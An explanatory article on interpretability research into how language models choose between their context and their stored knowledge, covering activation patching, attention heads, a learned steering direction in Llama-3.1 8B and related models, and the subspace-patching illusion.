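# Low-dimensional subspaces that control whether language models follow their context or their stored knowledge

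## Context, stored knowledge and directions inside a model

A language model that answers a question about a passage can take the answer from its context or from its stored knowledge. The context is the text in the prompt that supplies information, such as a passage, a document that a search system retrieved, or earlier turns of a conversation. Stored knowledge is what the model learned in training and can recall with no passage in front of it. The two usually agree, but in a knowledge conflict they give different answers to the same question. *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It* (Minder, Du and colleagues, 2024) gives a short example in which the context is "Paris is in England" and the question is "Where is Paris?" The answer is England according to the context and France according to stored knowledge.

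Activations are the numbers that a model computes as it processes a prompt. Minder and colleagues report that changing the value along one direction in these activations can switch the model between answering from its context and answering from its stored knowledge.

Such a switch would be useful because a model should not always follow the same source. Stored knowledge goes out of date. A model trained before the 2026 World Cup final will name Argentina as football's world champions unless its context mentions Spain's win. Documents can also be wrong. In May 2024 a search engine advised users to put glue in pizza sauce, repeating a joke from a forum thread. Questions about a single document can require both sources. Minder and colleagues describe a user who asks for the main argument of an opinion article, which the model should take from the article, and then for criticisms of that argument,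 for which it should draw on its stored knowledge.

Pham Van and Tran (2026), in *Don't Pick a Winner*, turn this into a small piece of decision theory. Let π be the share of contexts that are right in some application, and let S(1) and S(0) be a method's score on right and wrong contexts. A method that ignores π then scores

S(π) = π·S(1) + (1 − π)·S(0),

which is a straight line in π. The best attainable score at each π is the upper edge of all such lines, so a single fixed rule stays on top only where it happens to be the best one. In their tests with a Qwen model, methods that followed the context or chose implicitly scored 64 to 72 when the context was right (correct answers minus wrong ones, per 100 questions) and −57 to −74 when it was wrong. With round figures of 70 and −65, such a method scores about 56 where nine contexts in ten are right and −11 where only four in ten are. The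 size of the disagreement between the two sources does not help either, because it reveals that a conflict exists and leaves open which side is mistaken. Someone has to supply that information from outside, and a control that a developer can set is one way to do it.

### Which source wins by default

By default, recent models mostly follow the context. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, put one false sentence before each of 450 factual questions and counted how often five models repeated it. In a second condition, the model answered the question first and saw the false sentence in the next turn. A third condition, run on 100 of the questions, instructed the model to use its own knowledge and warned that the document might contain errors.

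| Model | False sentence alone | After the model has answered | Told to use own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.1% | 85.1% | 7.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4% | 84.0% | 6.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.6% | 96.0% | 11.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7% | 72.5% | 50.6% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.0% | 53.4% | 70.8% |

The instruction has the largest effect. When told to answer only from the document, all five models repeated the false sentence essentially every time. How well a model knows the fact also matters, at least after it has committed to an answer. GPT-5.5 switched from its own answer on 94.6% of obscure facts and 71.0% of famous ones.

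Lai and Huang (2026), in *FutureBench*, found a similar pattern with dated news events. Their default prompt lets the model use both the passage and its stored knowledge, and asks it to give the answer it believes correct when they conflict. With this prompt, GPT-5.1 adopted a planted false answer for 42.7% of events from before its training cutoff and for 92.0% of later ones, about which it had little to recall. The 42.7% is far below the near-total deference in the table, probably in part because of the prompt's wording, although the questions and models also differ. When Lai and Huang instead asked GPT-5.1 to check whether the passage was reliable and then answer from it, adoption on the older events rose to 74.8%. This prompt also included a rule that the passage has priority, which seems to have caused the increase.

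Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, tested 31 openly available models and found that larger ones tend to rely more on stored knowledge. All 31 followed the context more when a fluent passage supported its false claim. Rephrasing the question could shift a single model's reliance on stored knowledge by as much as 95 percentage points. Augenstein (2025), in *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge*, reports that context overrides unchanging facts more easily than facts that change often, which is roughly the opposite of what one would want. Augenstein also warns that artificial test sets exaggerate the role of conflicts, which are rare in text that real search systems retrieve. Nearly all the experiments on directions use artificial conflicts.

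Whether a model follows its context or its stored knowledge depends on the prompt and is not a fixed trait. Something inside the model must therefore differ between a prompt that produces "England" and one that produces "France".

### Directions in the residual stream

The models in question are transformers. They split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and pass them through a stack of layers. At every token position the model keeps a vector, a long list of numbers, that each layer reads from and adds to. This running vector is the residual stream. In the notation of Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Competition of Mechanisms*, with h for the vector, layer l updates it as

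hₗ = hₗ₋₁ + aₗ + mₗ,

where aₗ is the output of the layer's attention block, which moves information between token positions, and mₗ is the output of its feed-forward block (or MLP), which works on each position separately. GPT-2 small, a 2019 model that researchers still use for such studies, has 12 layers and 768 numbers per vector; Pythia-6.9B has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers. After the last layer the model converts the vector at the final position into a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. Those scores decide what comes next.

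A direction is a unit vector u (a vector of length 1) in the same space. The value of an activation h along u is the dot product u·h, a single number. For example, in two dimensions, if h = (2, 1) and u = (0.6, 0.8), the value is 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2. The part of h that lies along u is 2u = (1.2, 1.6), and the remainder, (0.8, −0.6), is at right angles to u.

Taking out the part along u is called projection, and the matrix P = uuᵀ performs it: Ph = (1.2, 1.6). Any activation then splits into two pieces,

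h = Ph + (I − P)h,

with I the identity matrix. A subspace is the set of all combinations of one or more directions, and its rank is the number of independent directions among them. One direction spans a line, of rank 1; two independent ones span a plane, of rank 2. The hypothesis behind this research is that a model represents some concepts in subspaces of very low rank, so that an experimenter could change one concept and leave the others alone.

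Overwriting the value replaces the old number with a chosen one and keeps the remainder. In the example, the remainder is (0.8, −0.6), so setting the value to −6 gives (0.8, −0.6) + (−6)(0.6, 0.8) = (−2.8, −5.4). Minder and colleagues used this kind of edit in Llama-3.1 8B, setting the value to −6 for stored knowledge and 6 for context.

The more common edit adds a fixed vector. Adding −8u to (2, 1) gives the same result as overwriting, (−2.8, −5.4), but only because the value started at 2. If the activation is instead (−3, −4), whose value is −5, adding −8u changes the value to −13, while overwriting changes it to −6. Addition preserves the differences between prompts because it moves every activation by the same amount, whereas overwriting gives every prompt the same value along u. Both are forms of steering, which means changing activations along a direction while the model runs in order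 to change its behaviour. In the additive version, the signed number that multiplies the direction (here −8) is the steering coefficient.

### Finding a direction and testing it

The simplest way to find a candidate direction is to compute a difference in means. Researchers run the model on one set of prompts where it should follow the context and another where it should follow stored knowledge, average the activations in each set, and subtract the second average from the first. If the averages were (3, 2) and (0, −2), the difference would be (3, 4), and dividing it by its length, 5, would give the u of the example. The method needs no training, but it picks up any average difference between the two sets, including differences in wording unrelated to the choice of source.

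Activation patching tests which activations affect a model's answer. The experimenter runs the model on a source prompt and saves some of its activations, then runs it on a target prompt and replaces the corresponding activations with the saved ones. Minder and colleagues use pairs of prompts with the same question and the same context, "The capital of France is London". The source prompt adds an instruction to ignore the context, and the target prompt adds an instruction to rely only on it. The instruction sets the intent, which is whether the model is meant to answer from the context or from stored knowledge. If the patched model answers "Paris" where it would have answered "London", the patched activations carry enough information to reverse the choice. The patch can replace a layer's whole output or only the part along u.

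Patching and steering both show that an edit changes the answer. *How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?* (2026) notes that an edit along a direction may do this even if the unedited model does not use natural variation along that direction to choose between context and stored knowledge. Patching gives somewhat better evidence that the model does, because the patched values come from real prompts, whereas a steering coefficient can push activations to values they never take without intervention.

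Researchers run these tests on two kinds of model. A base model is trained only to predict text, and an instruction-tuned model is a base model trained further to follow instructions. This further training can change which source a model follows, but the effect varies between model families. Fouilhé and colleagues found that it lowered the rate of answers from stored knowledge by 12.7 percentage points on average in the Qwen3 family and raised it by 20.9 points in the Instruct versions of Ministral-3. Even when their default behaviour differs, the two models could share an internal direction and have different values along it.

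### From attention heads to a subspace

Researchers first looked in attention heads for the source of the choice between context and stored knowledge. Each attention block contains several heads, and each head copies information from earlier token positions to the current one. Because the heads' outputs add up in the residual stream, a researcher can convert one head's output into token scores and see whether "Paris" or "London" scores higher.

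In *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023) gave models false statements about capital cities. Among the 384 heads in Pythia-1.4b, they found one "memory head" that strongly favoured the true capital. Multiplying its output by −0.7 raised the share of answers from the context from 26% to 86.2% and cut answers from stored knowledge from 43% to 4%. Amplifying the head had a much weaker effect, raising stored-knowledge answers only to about 50%. The same edits reduced both types of answer on other kinds of facts. The tokens that the head promotes are largely place names, so it seems more likely to supply geographical information than to act as a general switch between context and stored knowledge.

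Ortu and colleagues gave GPT-2 small prompts such as "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by", and it continued with the false answer 96% of the time. Two attention heads in late layers counteracted this, mainly by lowering the score of "Google"; they did little to raise the score of "Apple". Multiplying these heads' attention to the false word by five raised the share of correct answers from 4% to 50%, even though it changed only two of 33,264 attention values.

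The edit did not generalize well. Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, reproduced the main results on GPT-2 small and Pythia-6.9B, but in Llama 3.1 8B the corresponding edits raised correct answers only from 15% to 22%. In GPT-2 small, the edit worked best on cars and computers, where product names such as "Honda Aviator" already contain the answer. Turning the second sentence into a question, without any edit, brought correct answers to 49.8%.

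Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict*, steered models toward either source by removing attention heads. They scored each head by path patching, a finer form of activation patching. They recorded all heads on a prompt with a false capital, and again with a placeholder in its place. They then reran the first prompt with every head frozen except one, which took its output from the second run. The head's score was the resulting change in the balance between the two answers. Averaged over eight models, removing heads that worked against stored knowledge raised the share of answers from that source from 49.7% to 93.7%, while removing heads that worked against the context raised the share of answers from the context from 50.3% to 88.8%. Removing heads chosen on capitals also helped with other relations, though sometimes much less. In GPT-2 XL, stored-knowledge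 answers rose from 59.2% to 97.9% on capitals and from 37.2% to 50.9% on questions about countries. Jin and colleagues suggested that memory heads and context heads may play mutually exclusive roles.

Li, Chen and Tong (2025), in *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, cast doubt on that suggestion. In Gemma-2b, they identified the four heads whose removal most increased the probability of the context's answer when the conflict was a single false sentence. They then replaced the sentence with a coherent paragraph making the same false claim. The effect reversed for two of the four heads. Removing one of these had raised the probability by 0.13 but now lowered it by 0.17. Removing more heads could also reduce the gain, even when removing each one alone helped. In the paragraph condition, the probability of the stored-knowledge answer rose from 0.03 to 0.24 with the best three heads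 removed, but was only 0.14 with ten removed. Li and colleagues attribute this to the residual stream, through which an edit to an early head changes the input to later heads and therefore their behaviour.

If a head's role depends on its input, that input may encode the choice between context and stored knowledge. Minder and colleagues objected that research on heads had covered which components promote each answer, but not how a model deliberately decides between them. They reasoned that a model that can follow instructions to use either source must at least recall one answer, extract the other from the context, and decide which to give. Because the decision is binary, a single direction in the residual stream might be enough to encode it, and later layers would retrieve one answer or the other depending on the value along that direction.

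## An intervention experiment that learned a single controlling direction

To look for such a direction, Minder and colleagues needed a model that could follow either its context or its stored knowledge on request, and pairs of prompts that differed only in the request. They worked mainly with Llama-3.1 8B, which has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per vector, and repeated the experiment on two other models.

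### The task and the score

In the task, called controllable context sensitivity, each item combines a question, a context that gives a false answer to it, and an intent to follow or ignore the context. In one item, the context is a paragraph about "Bamako, the capital of Lima", and the model must complete "Bamako, the capital of". The correct answer is Lima if the prompt adds "Only consider the context in answering the query" and Mali if it adds "Ignore the context in answering the query". The rest of the prompt stays the same, so any difference between the model's activations on the two prompts must come from the instruction.

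The items come from BaseFakepedia, a dataset that Monea, Peyrard and colleagues (2023) introduced in *A Glitch in the Matrix?* It covers 23 kinds of relation, such as a country's capital, a person's citizenship and the maker of a product. A language model wrote the paragraphs, each of which gives a false claim along with supporting detail. For example, the Bamako paragraph places the city in Peru and recommends its Peruvian cuisine.

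The score is pair accuracy. A model earns credit for an item only if it answers correctly under both intents:

PairAcc = (1/N) Σ 1[answer when told to follow the context = context answer] × 1[answer when told to ignore it = stored answer],

where N is the number of items and 1[·] equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. A model that always follows the context gets half of the individual prompts right, but its pair accuracy is 0. A model with a pair accuracy of 95% must be right at least 95% of the time under each instruction.

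Minder and colleagues prepared the instruction-tuned Llama model for the task in two ways. The first was fine-tuning on 2,048 BaseFakepedia examples with QLoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small additional matrices, here only in the attention blocks. The second left the weights unchanged and placed ten solved examples before the question. These examples can show the same paragraph twice, once with the answer Lima and once with the answer Mali, to demonstrate how the instruction changes the answer.

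On new BaseFakepedia items, pair accuracy was about 90% after fine-tuning and about 88% with the ten examples. (A later comparison in the same paper lists 95% for the fine-tuned model, with no explanation of the difference.) Since ten examples worked nearly as well as 2,048 on this dataset, the model probably had most of the required ability before fine-tuning.

They also tried stating the intent as a number, "Context weight: 0" or "Context weight: 1". A model trained on the numbers followed the verbal instructions well, but a model trained on the verbal instructions followed the numbers poorly. They searched for a direction in the model trained on verbal instructions.

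### Which layers carry the choice

The experimenters next looked for the layers that handle each part of the task: recalling the stored answer, extracting the answer from the context, and choosing between them. They used activation patching, replacing only the outputs of attention blocks and only at the last token of the prompt, where the model produces its next word.

The second restriction leaves out the MLPs, where much of a model's factual knowledge seems to be stored. Minder and colleagues argue that MLPs at earlier positions retrieve the facts and that attention then carries them to the last token. To check this, they tried to transfer a stored answer from one prompt to another by patching the MLP outputs of every layer at the last token. The average probability of the transferred answer never exceeded 54%, whereas patching the attention outputs of seven layers brought it to 86%.

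Each part of the task needs its own kind of prompt pair. Every question in the table asks for the capital of France unless otherwise noted.

| Target of the search | Source prompt | Target prompt | Effect of a successful patch | Attention layers found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intent, toward stored knowledge | Context says London; ignore it | Same context; follow it | Paris replaces London | 12–16 |
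| Intent, toward the context | Context says London; follow it | Same context; ignore it | London replaces Paris | 12–16 |
| Stored answer | Ignore the context; capital of France? | Ignore the context; capital of Italy? | Paris replaces Rome | 13–18, then 24 |
| Context answer | Context says London; follow it | Context says Rome; follow it | London replaces Rome | Mainly after 24 |

Trying every combination of layers is impractical, because 32 layers have 2³², or about 4.3 billion, subsets. Minder and colleagues therefore needed a way to see how close a patch came to working. They used the token identity patchscope, which turns a residual-stream vector from any layer into token probabilities. It inserts the vector into a second run of the same model, on a short prompt that leads the model to name whatever token the vector represents. This let them follow the probabilities of "Paris" and "London"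 from layer to layer.

The search has three steps:

1. Patch the attention outputs from the first layer upward, adding one layer at a time, until the patchscope gives the source answer a probability of at least 88% at some layer. This sets the end of the base range.
2. Drop layers from the start of the range for as long as the probability stays that high. The layers that remain are the base range.
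3. Look at the model's final output. If the source answer does not lead the target answer by at least 30 percentage points, some later layer is suppressing it. Add the next layer at which the source answer's probability changes by more than 5 points, and repeat until the lead is large enough.

The number of runs grows roughly in proportion to the number of layers. For the stored answer, the first two steps gave layers 13 to 18. With these patched, the source answer was most probable between layers 17 and 23, then became less probable. Patching layer 24 as well removed this suppression. The 86% figure comes from patching these seven layers.

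For the intent, patching layers 12 to 16 was enough to switch the answer in both directions (an appendix gives the range as 13 to 16). These layers could be writing either the intent or the chosen answer into the residual stream. The switch toward stored knowledge does not distinguish between these possibilities, because the stored answer arrives at almost the same layers. In the switch toward the context, however, the patched model answered "London" even though "London" remained improbable until after layer 24, well past the last patched layer. The patch must therefore have carried something other than the answer, which caused later layers to fetch it. Minder and colleagues conclude that this was the intent.

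They suggest that layer 24 reads the intent and loads the corresponding answer. In the two searches for an answer, without this layer, the context answer never became the most probable token in their main test, and the probability of the stored answer fell considerably. This explanation remains a hypothesis. The search finds one sufficient set of layers, and further tests found other sets with the same effect, so the layer numbers are best treated as approximate. The next step required only a point by which the intent had arrived, so they used the end of its base range, layer 16.

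### Learning the direction

Let hₛ and hₜ be the residual-stream vectors at the last token after layer 16, on the source prompt and on the target prompt. Minder and colleagues assumed that the intent occupies a single direction u. With the projection P = uuᵀ, they replaced the part of the target vector along u with the corresponding part of the source vector:

h̃ₜ = (I − P)hₜ + Phₛ.

Substituting uuᵀ for P and collecting terms gives

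h̃ₜ = hₜ + (u·hₛ − u·hₜ)u.

The patch thus adds u multiplied by the difference between the two prompts' values. For the earlier direction u = (0.6, 0.8), a target vector (2, 1) has value 2 and a source vector (−3, −4) has value −5. The difference is −5 − 2 = −7, so the patched vector is (2, 1) − 7(0.6, 0.8) = (−2.2, −4.6). Its value along u is now −5, as on the source prompt, and the component perpendicular to u is unchanged.

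What remains is to find u. Training searches for the direction that makes the patched model give the source prompt's answer, by minimizing

J(u) = −(1/N) Σ log p̃(aₛ | t).

Here N is the number of prompt pairs, aₛ is the correct answer to the source prompt, and p̃(aₛ | t) is the patched model's probability of giving that answer on the target prompt t. In the Bamako item, suppose the target prompt includes the instruction to follow the context, so the unpatched model answers "Lima". The source prompt includes the instruction to ignore the context, so aₛ is "Mali". If the patched model gives "Mali" a probability of 0.1, the pair adds 2.30 to the sum, and if it gives "Mali" a probability of 0.9, the pair adds 0.11. Gradient descent adjusts u to reduce the sum, keeping u at length 1 and the model's weights frozen.

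The training data include swaps both ways, so a vector that only promotes stored knowledge would do badly on half of them. The data contain only items that the fine-tuned model already answered correctly under both instructions. A vector could not supply a fact the model had never learned, so this restriction focuses training on the choice between two available answers.

This procedure is a version of distributed alignment search, a general method for finding a subspace that an experimenter can swap between two runs with a predictable effect on the output. The method can learn several directions at once, but Minder and colleagues fixed the number at one in advance. Training selects the direction for its effect on the answer, even if it accounts for little of the average difference between the two sets of prompts, which is what a difference in means captures.

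### Setting the value by hand

The swap still requires a second prompt that contains the opposite instruction. For the main test, the experimenters took the instruction out of the prompt altogether and replaced the value along u with a constant c:

h̃ = (I − P)h + cu = h + (c − u·h)u.

They chose the two constants, −6 for stored knowledge and 6 for the context, by their performance on a validation set.

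In the Bamako item, the prompt now contains a general instruction to answer in one word, the paragraph about Peru, and the phrase to complete. The model processes it normally through layer 16. Suppose the value along u at the last token is then 2. The experimenter adds −8u to request stored knowledge, which brings the value to −6, or 4u to request the context's answer, which brings it to 6. The remaining layers run without further changes. If the edit succeeds, the model answers "Mali" in the first case and "Lima" in the second.

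Another item asks for the citizenship of Pasi Rautiainen, whom the context describes as a Finnish-born artist with honorary citizenship of Tunisia. The constants are again −6 and 6, although the correct answers are Finland and Tunisia. Since the same two constants are used for thousands of different questions, they can only affect which answer the later layers retrieve, not contain the answers themselves. The rest of the vector has to supply what those layers need to retrieve the answer.

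With this edit and no instruction, the fine-tuned model reached a pair accuracy of 83%, against 95% with the instruction and no edit. Without either one, the score would be 0, because the two prompts in a pair would be identical and the model would give the same answer to both. The entire 83% therefore comes from changing one value at one layer. The general instruction also tells the model to answer "considering the provided context", so the edit toward stored knowledge has to overcome a mild push toward the context.

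The 12 points may be missing because some information about the intent lies outside u or reaches the last token after layer 16. A fixed value of 6 or −6 may also suit some prompts less well than the value an instruction would have produced. Pair accuracy cannot distinguish these explanations or show whether the edit fails more often when steering toward one source than toward the other.

Fine-tuning does not seem to have created the direction, because Minder and colleagues also used it to steer versions of Llama-3.1 8B not trained on the task.

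### The same procedure in Gemma and Mistral

Minder and colleagues repeated the procedure with Gemma-2 9B and Mistral-v0.3 7B. After fine-tuning, the instruction-tuned versions of the three models solved the task with 85–95% accuracy. In both Gemma and Mistral, they found a single direction that gave control comparable to or better than that of an explicit instruction. Their code repository lists the layers.

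| Model | Layer | Value for stored knowledge | Value for context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 8B | 16 | −6 | 6 |
| Gemma-2 9B | 27 | −100 | 150 |
| Mistral-v0.3 7B | 16 | 5 | −5 |

The signs are arbitrary because reversing u leaves P = uuᵀ unchanged, so training is equally likely to produce either orientation. The repository's recommended values for Llama are 6 for stored knowledge and −6 for the context, the reverse of the paper's. Anyone who reuses the published direction should first check on a few examples which sign goes with which source.

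The sizes are not comparable between models either. Gemma's activations are on a larger scale, which probably explains its much larger settings. Those settings are also centered on 25 rather than zero, so zero is not necessarily neutral between the two sources. The experimenters had to learn a separate direction for each model, in that model's own activation space. The repeats therefore support the claim that a single direction is enough in each of several model families, but they are not evidence that the families share one.

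### Limits of the design

The paired prompts rule out several explanations that were a problem for the research on attention heads. Both prompts in a pair contain the same question and context, so the effect of the direction u cannot come from the topic, how well known the fact is, or how persuasive the passage is. The instructions do differ within each pair, so u might depend on specific words such as "ignore". But the edit still selects the source in the test with fixed values, which contains no such words.

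This control requires a narrow task. The model answers in one word, and only two answers count. The context is always false, so following it always means repeating an error. The model never has to combine the two sources, express doubt, or work out for itself which source to trust. Minder and colleagues also observe that steering toward the context works better when the model can copy the answer directly than when it has to reason from the context.

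Lou, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested the method on longer answers in *Which Knowledge Should LLMs Trust?*, as a baseline for their own direction. They used NQ-Swap, a set of real search questions with passages in which a substitute replaces the true answer. The model wrote freely, and they searched the first 256 tokens for the two answers. In the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1 8B, the method raised the rate of answers from stored knowledge from 33.7% to 53.5%, but the rate of answers from the context only from 49.4% to 52.3%.

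If they had scored pairs, the result could have been at most 52.3%, the lower of the two steered rates. This is well below 83%, although the comparison is loose. Their model was not fine-tuned on the task, and their scoring is strict in a different way, because an output that contains both answers, such as "The first comic was published in 1984, not 1999", counts for neither source. They may also have tuned this baseline less carefully than their own method. Even so, the weak effect toward the context suggests that the near-complete control on BaseFakepedia depends partly on the one-word format and on a model trained for the task.

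The edit also applies only at the last token of the prompt, which is where the model selects a one-word answer. In a longer answer, the model may switch between the context and its stored knowledge several times, and the experiment does not show how one edit before the first word would affect a later sentence.

### Random directions and removal

The paper lacks two common control experiments. One replaces u with a random direction, to test whether any edit of similar size would have the same effect. The other removes u, to test whether the model depends on it.

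The missing random test is the less serious gap. To raise pair accuracy, an edit must produce two specific answers from the same prompt, one with each setting, and a random edit is unlikely to do this for most items. Later experiments with other directions support this. Lou and colleagues computed control directions from random splits of their prompts, and steering with these had almost no effect. Llama gave 32.2% of its answers from stored knowledge, compared with 33.7% without steering.

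Random directions are an easy standard to beat, however. Activations vary far more along some directions than along others, and a random direction mostly misses the ones that matter. *How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?* includes stricter controls. Its experiments keep a false claim fixed and change how authoritative it sounds, from "an unverified rumor" to "definitely". They then exchange the values along an "authority direction" between the two versions at eight layers. In Llama-3.1 8B the exchange closed 56% of the difference in how often the model followed the context. (On this scale, 100% would eliminate the difference and 200% would reverse it.)

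Random directions closed almost none of the difference. Directions taken from actual differences between activations, with the authority component removed, were more effective, and the best had about a third of the authority direction's effect. Compared with further controls that matched the overall pattern of variation in the activations, the authority direction was only 1.2 times as effective in Llama, but 7 times as effective in a Qwen model. The context-sensitivity direction might do better, because training selected it for its effect on the answer, but no one has reported testing it against such controls.

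Removing u would test whether the model relies on it to follow the instructions. The experimenter would leave the instruction in the prompt, set the value along u to the same neutral number for every item, and measure how far pair accuracy fell from 95%. If the model still followed the instructions, it could not be relying on u at that layer, even if u works well for steering. A large fall would suggest that the instructions act through u.

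Even the exchange of natural values can mislead here. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) describes an "interpretability illusion" in which patching a subspace changes a model's output although the model does not normally use that subspace. A case with two coordinates shows how this can happen. Suppose that the first coordinate is 1 when the intent is to follow the context and −1 when it is to follow stored knowledge, but that no later layer reads it. The second is always 0 in normal use, but later layers would respond if it changed. Let u = (1, 1)/√2. The source vector (1, 0) has the value 1/√2 along u, and the target vector (−1, 0) has the value −1/√2. The patch adds the difference, √2, times u:

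(−1, 0) + √2 · (1, 1)/√2 = (0, 1).

The second coordinate is now 1, a value it never has in normal use, and this may change the answer. But the unpatched model must be making its choice in some other way. Removing the part along u also disturbs the second coordinate in this case, because it turns (1, 0) into (0.5, −0.5). Exchanging each coordinate separately would expose the problem, since neither exchange would change the answer.

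A direction learned by gradient descent is open to this objection, because the training rewards any u that changes the answer, including a mixture of this kind. The layer search provides some independent evidence, because patching whole attention outputs at layers 12 to 16 switched the source the model used without any learned direction. This shows that the residual stream contains information about the intent by layer 16, but not how much of that information lies along u.

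## Transfer between fine-tuned, instruction-tuned and base models

Minder and colleagues learned the direction u from a single model, the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1 8B after fine-tuning on the task. To test whether fine-tuning had created the mechanism that responds to u, they set the value along u in other versions of the model, again without an instruction about which source to follow. If fine-tuning had created the mechanism, setting this value should have little effect in a Llama model without that training.

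### Results in other versions of Llama

Steering reached a pair accuracy of 73% in the instruction-tuned model, which had no training on the task and no solved examples in the prompt. The model did much worse when the prompt stated the intent in words. It could evidently retrieve both answers for most items, but a sentence such as "Ignore the context in answering the query" often failed to make it give the right one. Much of the benefit of fine-tuning may therefore be that the model more reliably chooses the answer the instruction asks for.

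The base model did even better when the prompt contained ten solved examples. Its steered score was well above its score with instructions, and above the 83% of the fine-tuned model that supplied the direction u. With no examples, the base model scored 0%. A base model fine-tuned on the task responded only weakly to steering. In Gemma and Mistral, the direction from the fine-tuned model could also steer the unmodified instruction-tuned and base models of the same family.

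Minder and colleagues propose that the direction u is fundamental to the model, and that fine-tuning and solved examples are different ways of learning to set its value. Their best evidence is the base model's result with ten examples. Examples in a prompt change no weights, so the later layers of the base model must already respond to u, and pretraining must have produced that response. The base model's two poor results are harder to reconcile with the proposal.

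### Why steering fails in two of the base configurations

Minder and colleagues attribute the 0% to the base model not having learned to follow instructions, which leaves it unable to do the task without examples. This is plausible, but a pair accuracy of 0 can arise in several ways. The model may have repeated the context's answer whatever the value along u, which would mean the direction had no effect, or it may have written neither answer, in which case the test could not measure the direction's effect.

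The prompt format makes the second possibility more likely. The base models received the same chat template as the instruction-tuned ones, with special markers around the system message and each turn. A base model has probably seen few such markers in training, if any. The questions are unfinished phrases such as "Bamako, the capital of", which a base model would readily complete in plain text. But in the template, a marker ending the user's turn comes directly after the phrase. The ten examples fix this problem by showing single-word answers in the right place.

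Both explanations predict failure without examples and success with them. A plain-text prompt that gives the paragraph and then the phrase to complete would distinguish between the two explanations. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, adapted their prompts for this reason. To draw out a character trait from base models, they replaced the system message with a third-person description of a character and turned the user's question into a situation that the character faces.

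Minder and colleagues suggest that the fine-tuned base model's weights are probably the furthest from those of the model that supplied u. Whether they are depends on how similar the weight changes from the two fine-tuning runs are. Write B for the base weights, D for the change from instruction tuning, and F and G for the changes from fine-tuning the instruction-tuned and the base model on the task. The model that supplied u has weights B + D + F, so it differs from the plain base model by D + F and from the fine-tuned base model by D + F − G. If F and G are unrelated, the fine-tuned base model is the furthest away. But F and G come from training on the same task, and if they are similar, they partly cancel, which would bring the fine-tuned base model closer than the plain one. Minder and colleagues offer their explanation as a hypothesis and give no measured distances.

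There are at least two other possibilities. Fine-tuning may have changed the scale of the activations, so that the values −6 and 6 no longer suit this model. Or the base model may have learned to follow the instruction mostly without using u, which would count against the idea that every learning method ends up setting the same value. An experimenter could test this by learning a new direction in the fine-tuned base model and comparing it with u. If the new direction worked well but differed from u, the two fine-tuned models would be using different directions for the same task.

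### The gap between the two intents

All of these results come from editing activations, but Minder and colleagues also measured the value along u without editing, on prompts that contained an instruction. For each version of the model, they calculated the gap between the average value on prompts asking for the context's answer and the average on prompts asking for stored knowledge. If these averages were 4 and −3, for example, the gap would be 7.

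Versions with a larger gap tended to do the task better. The correlation between the gap and pair accuracy was 0.908 in Llama and above 0.87 in Gemma and Mistral, which each had their own direction. This fits the results for the unmodified instruction-tuned model. If a verbal instruction moves the value along u only slightly, the model will often fail to follow the instruction, and setting the value directly will produce a large improvement.

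Each point in this correlation is one model configuration, either the base or the instruction-tuned model with no examples, with ten examples or with fine-tuning. That makes six configurations, or up to twelve if the verbal and numerical ways of stating the intent are counted separately. The correlation therefore probably rests on six to twelve points per model family, however many questions went into each average. The usual 95% confidence interval around 0.908 runs from about 0.37 to 0.99 with six independent points, and from about 0.70 to 0.97 with twelve. The points are not independent, though, because several configurations share the same weights.

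A strong correlation is also partly to be expected, because a model that ignores the instruction will have low pair accuracy and a small gap along almost any direction that reflects the intent. Comparing the correlation with those for other such directions would make it more informative. A test within a single model would be stronger still. If the model relies on u, it should fail mostly on the items where the value along u is on the wrong side. This test would use thousands of items instead of about a dozen configurations.

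### The illusion in subspace patching

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, by Makelov, Lange and Nanda, raises the main objection to experiments of this kind. The problem it describes occurs in the earlier example with two coordinates, a and b, where a patch along (1, 1)/√2 changed the output by moving b from 0 to 1. The paper calls a coordinate like a "disconnected", because it varies with the intent but has no effect on later layers, and one like b "dormant", because it could affect later layers but never varies in normal use. The patched direction correlates with the intent because it includes a, but patching it changes the output because it includes b.

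They also give a small network in which such a patch has exactly the same effect on the output as patching the genuine mechanism. The network takes a number x, computes the hidden values (x, 0, x), and outputs twice the second value plus the third. It therefore outputs x, and the input affects the output only through the third value. Suppose x = 1, with hidden values (1, 0, 1), and we patch it from x = 5, with hidden values (5, 0, 5), along (1, 1, 0)/√2. The patch adds (2, 2, 0), which gives (3, 2, 1) and an output of 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. Patching the third value would also give 5, so an experimenter could not distinguish the two edits from the outputs alone.

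Makelov and colleagues looked for the effect in a real model, GPT-2 small, using sentences that name two people and then repeat one of the names. In one example, Mary and John go to a store, and the sentence breaks off after "John gave a bottle of milk to". The model correctly continues with "Mary", partly by tracking whether the repeated name came first or second. They used distributed alignment search, the method also used to find the context-sensitivity direction, to learn one direction for this information inside the MLP of layer 8 and another in the residual stream after that layer. Earlier research had found that this MLP contributes little to the task.

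The table shows how much of the model's preference for the correct name each patch removed. A value above 100% means that the patched model prefers the wrong name on average.

| What the patch replaces | Inside the MLP | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The value along the learned direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same, after removing the disconnected part of the direction | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

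The direction in the MLP loses most of its effect without its disconnected part, and patching the whole MLP activation has no useful effect. Both results are expected under the illusion. In the two-coordinate case, replacing both coordinates of (−1, 0) gives (1, 0), and b stays at 0. The direction in the residual stream keeps nearly all of its effect in both tests. Makelov and colleagues also found effective directions in the MLP after replacing its weights with random numbers, so such a direction can exist even where training has stored nothing.

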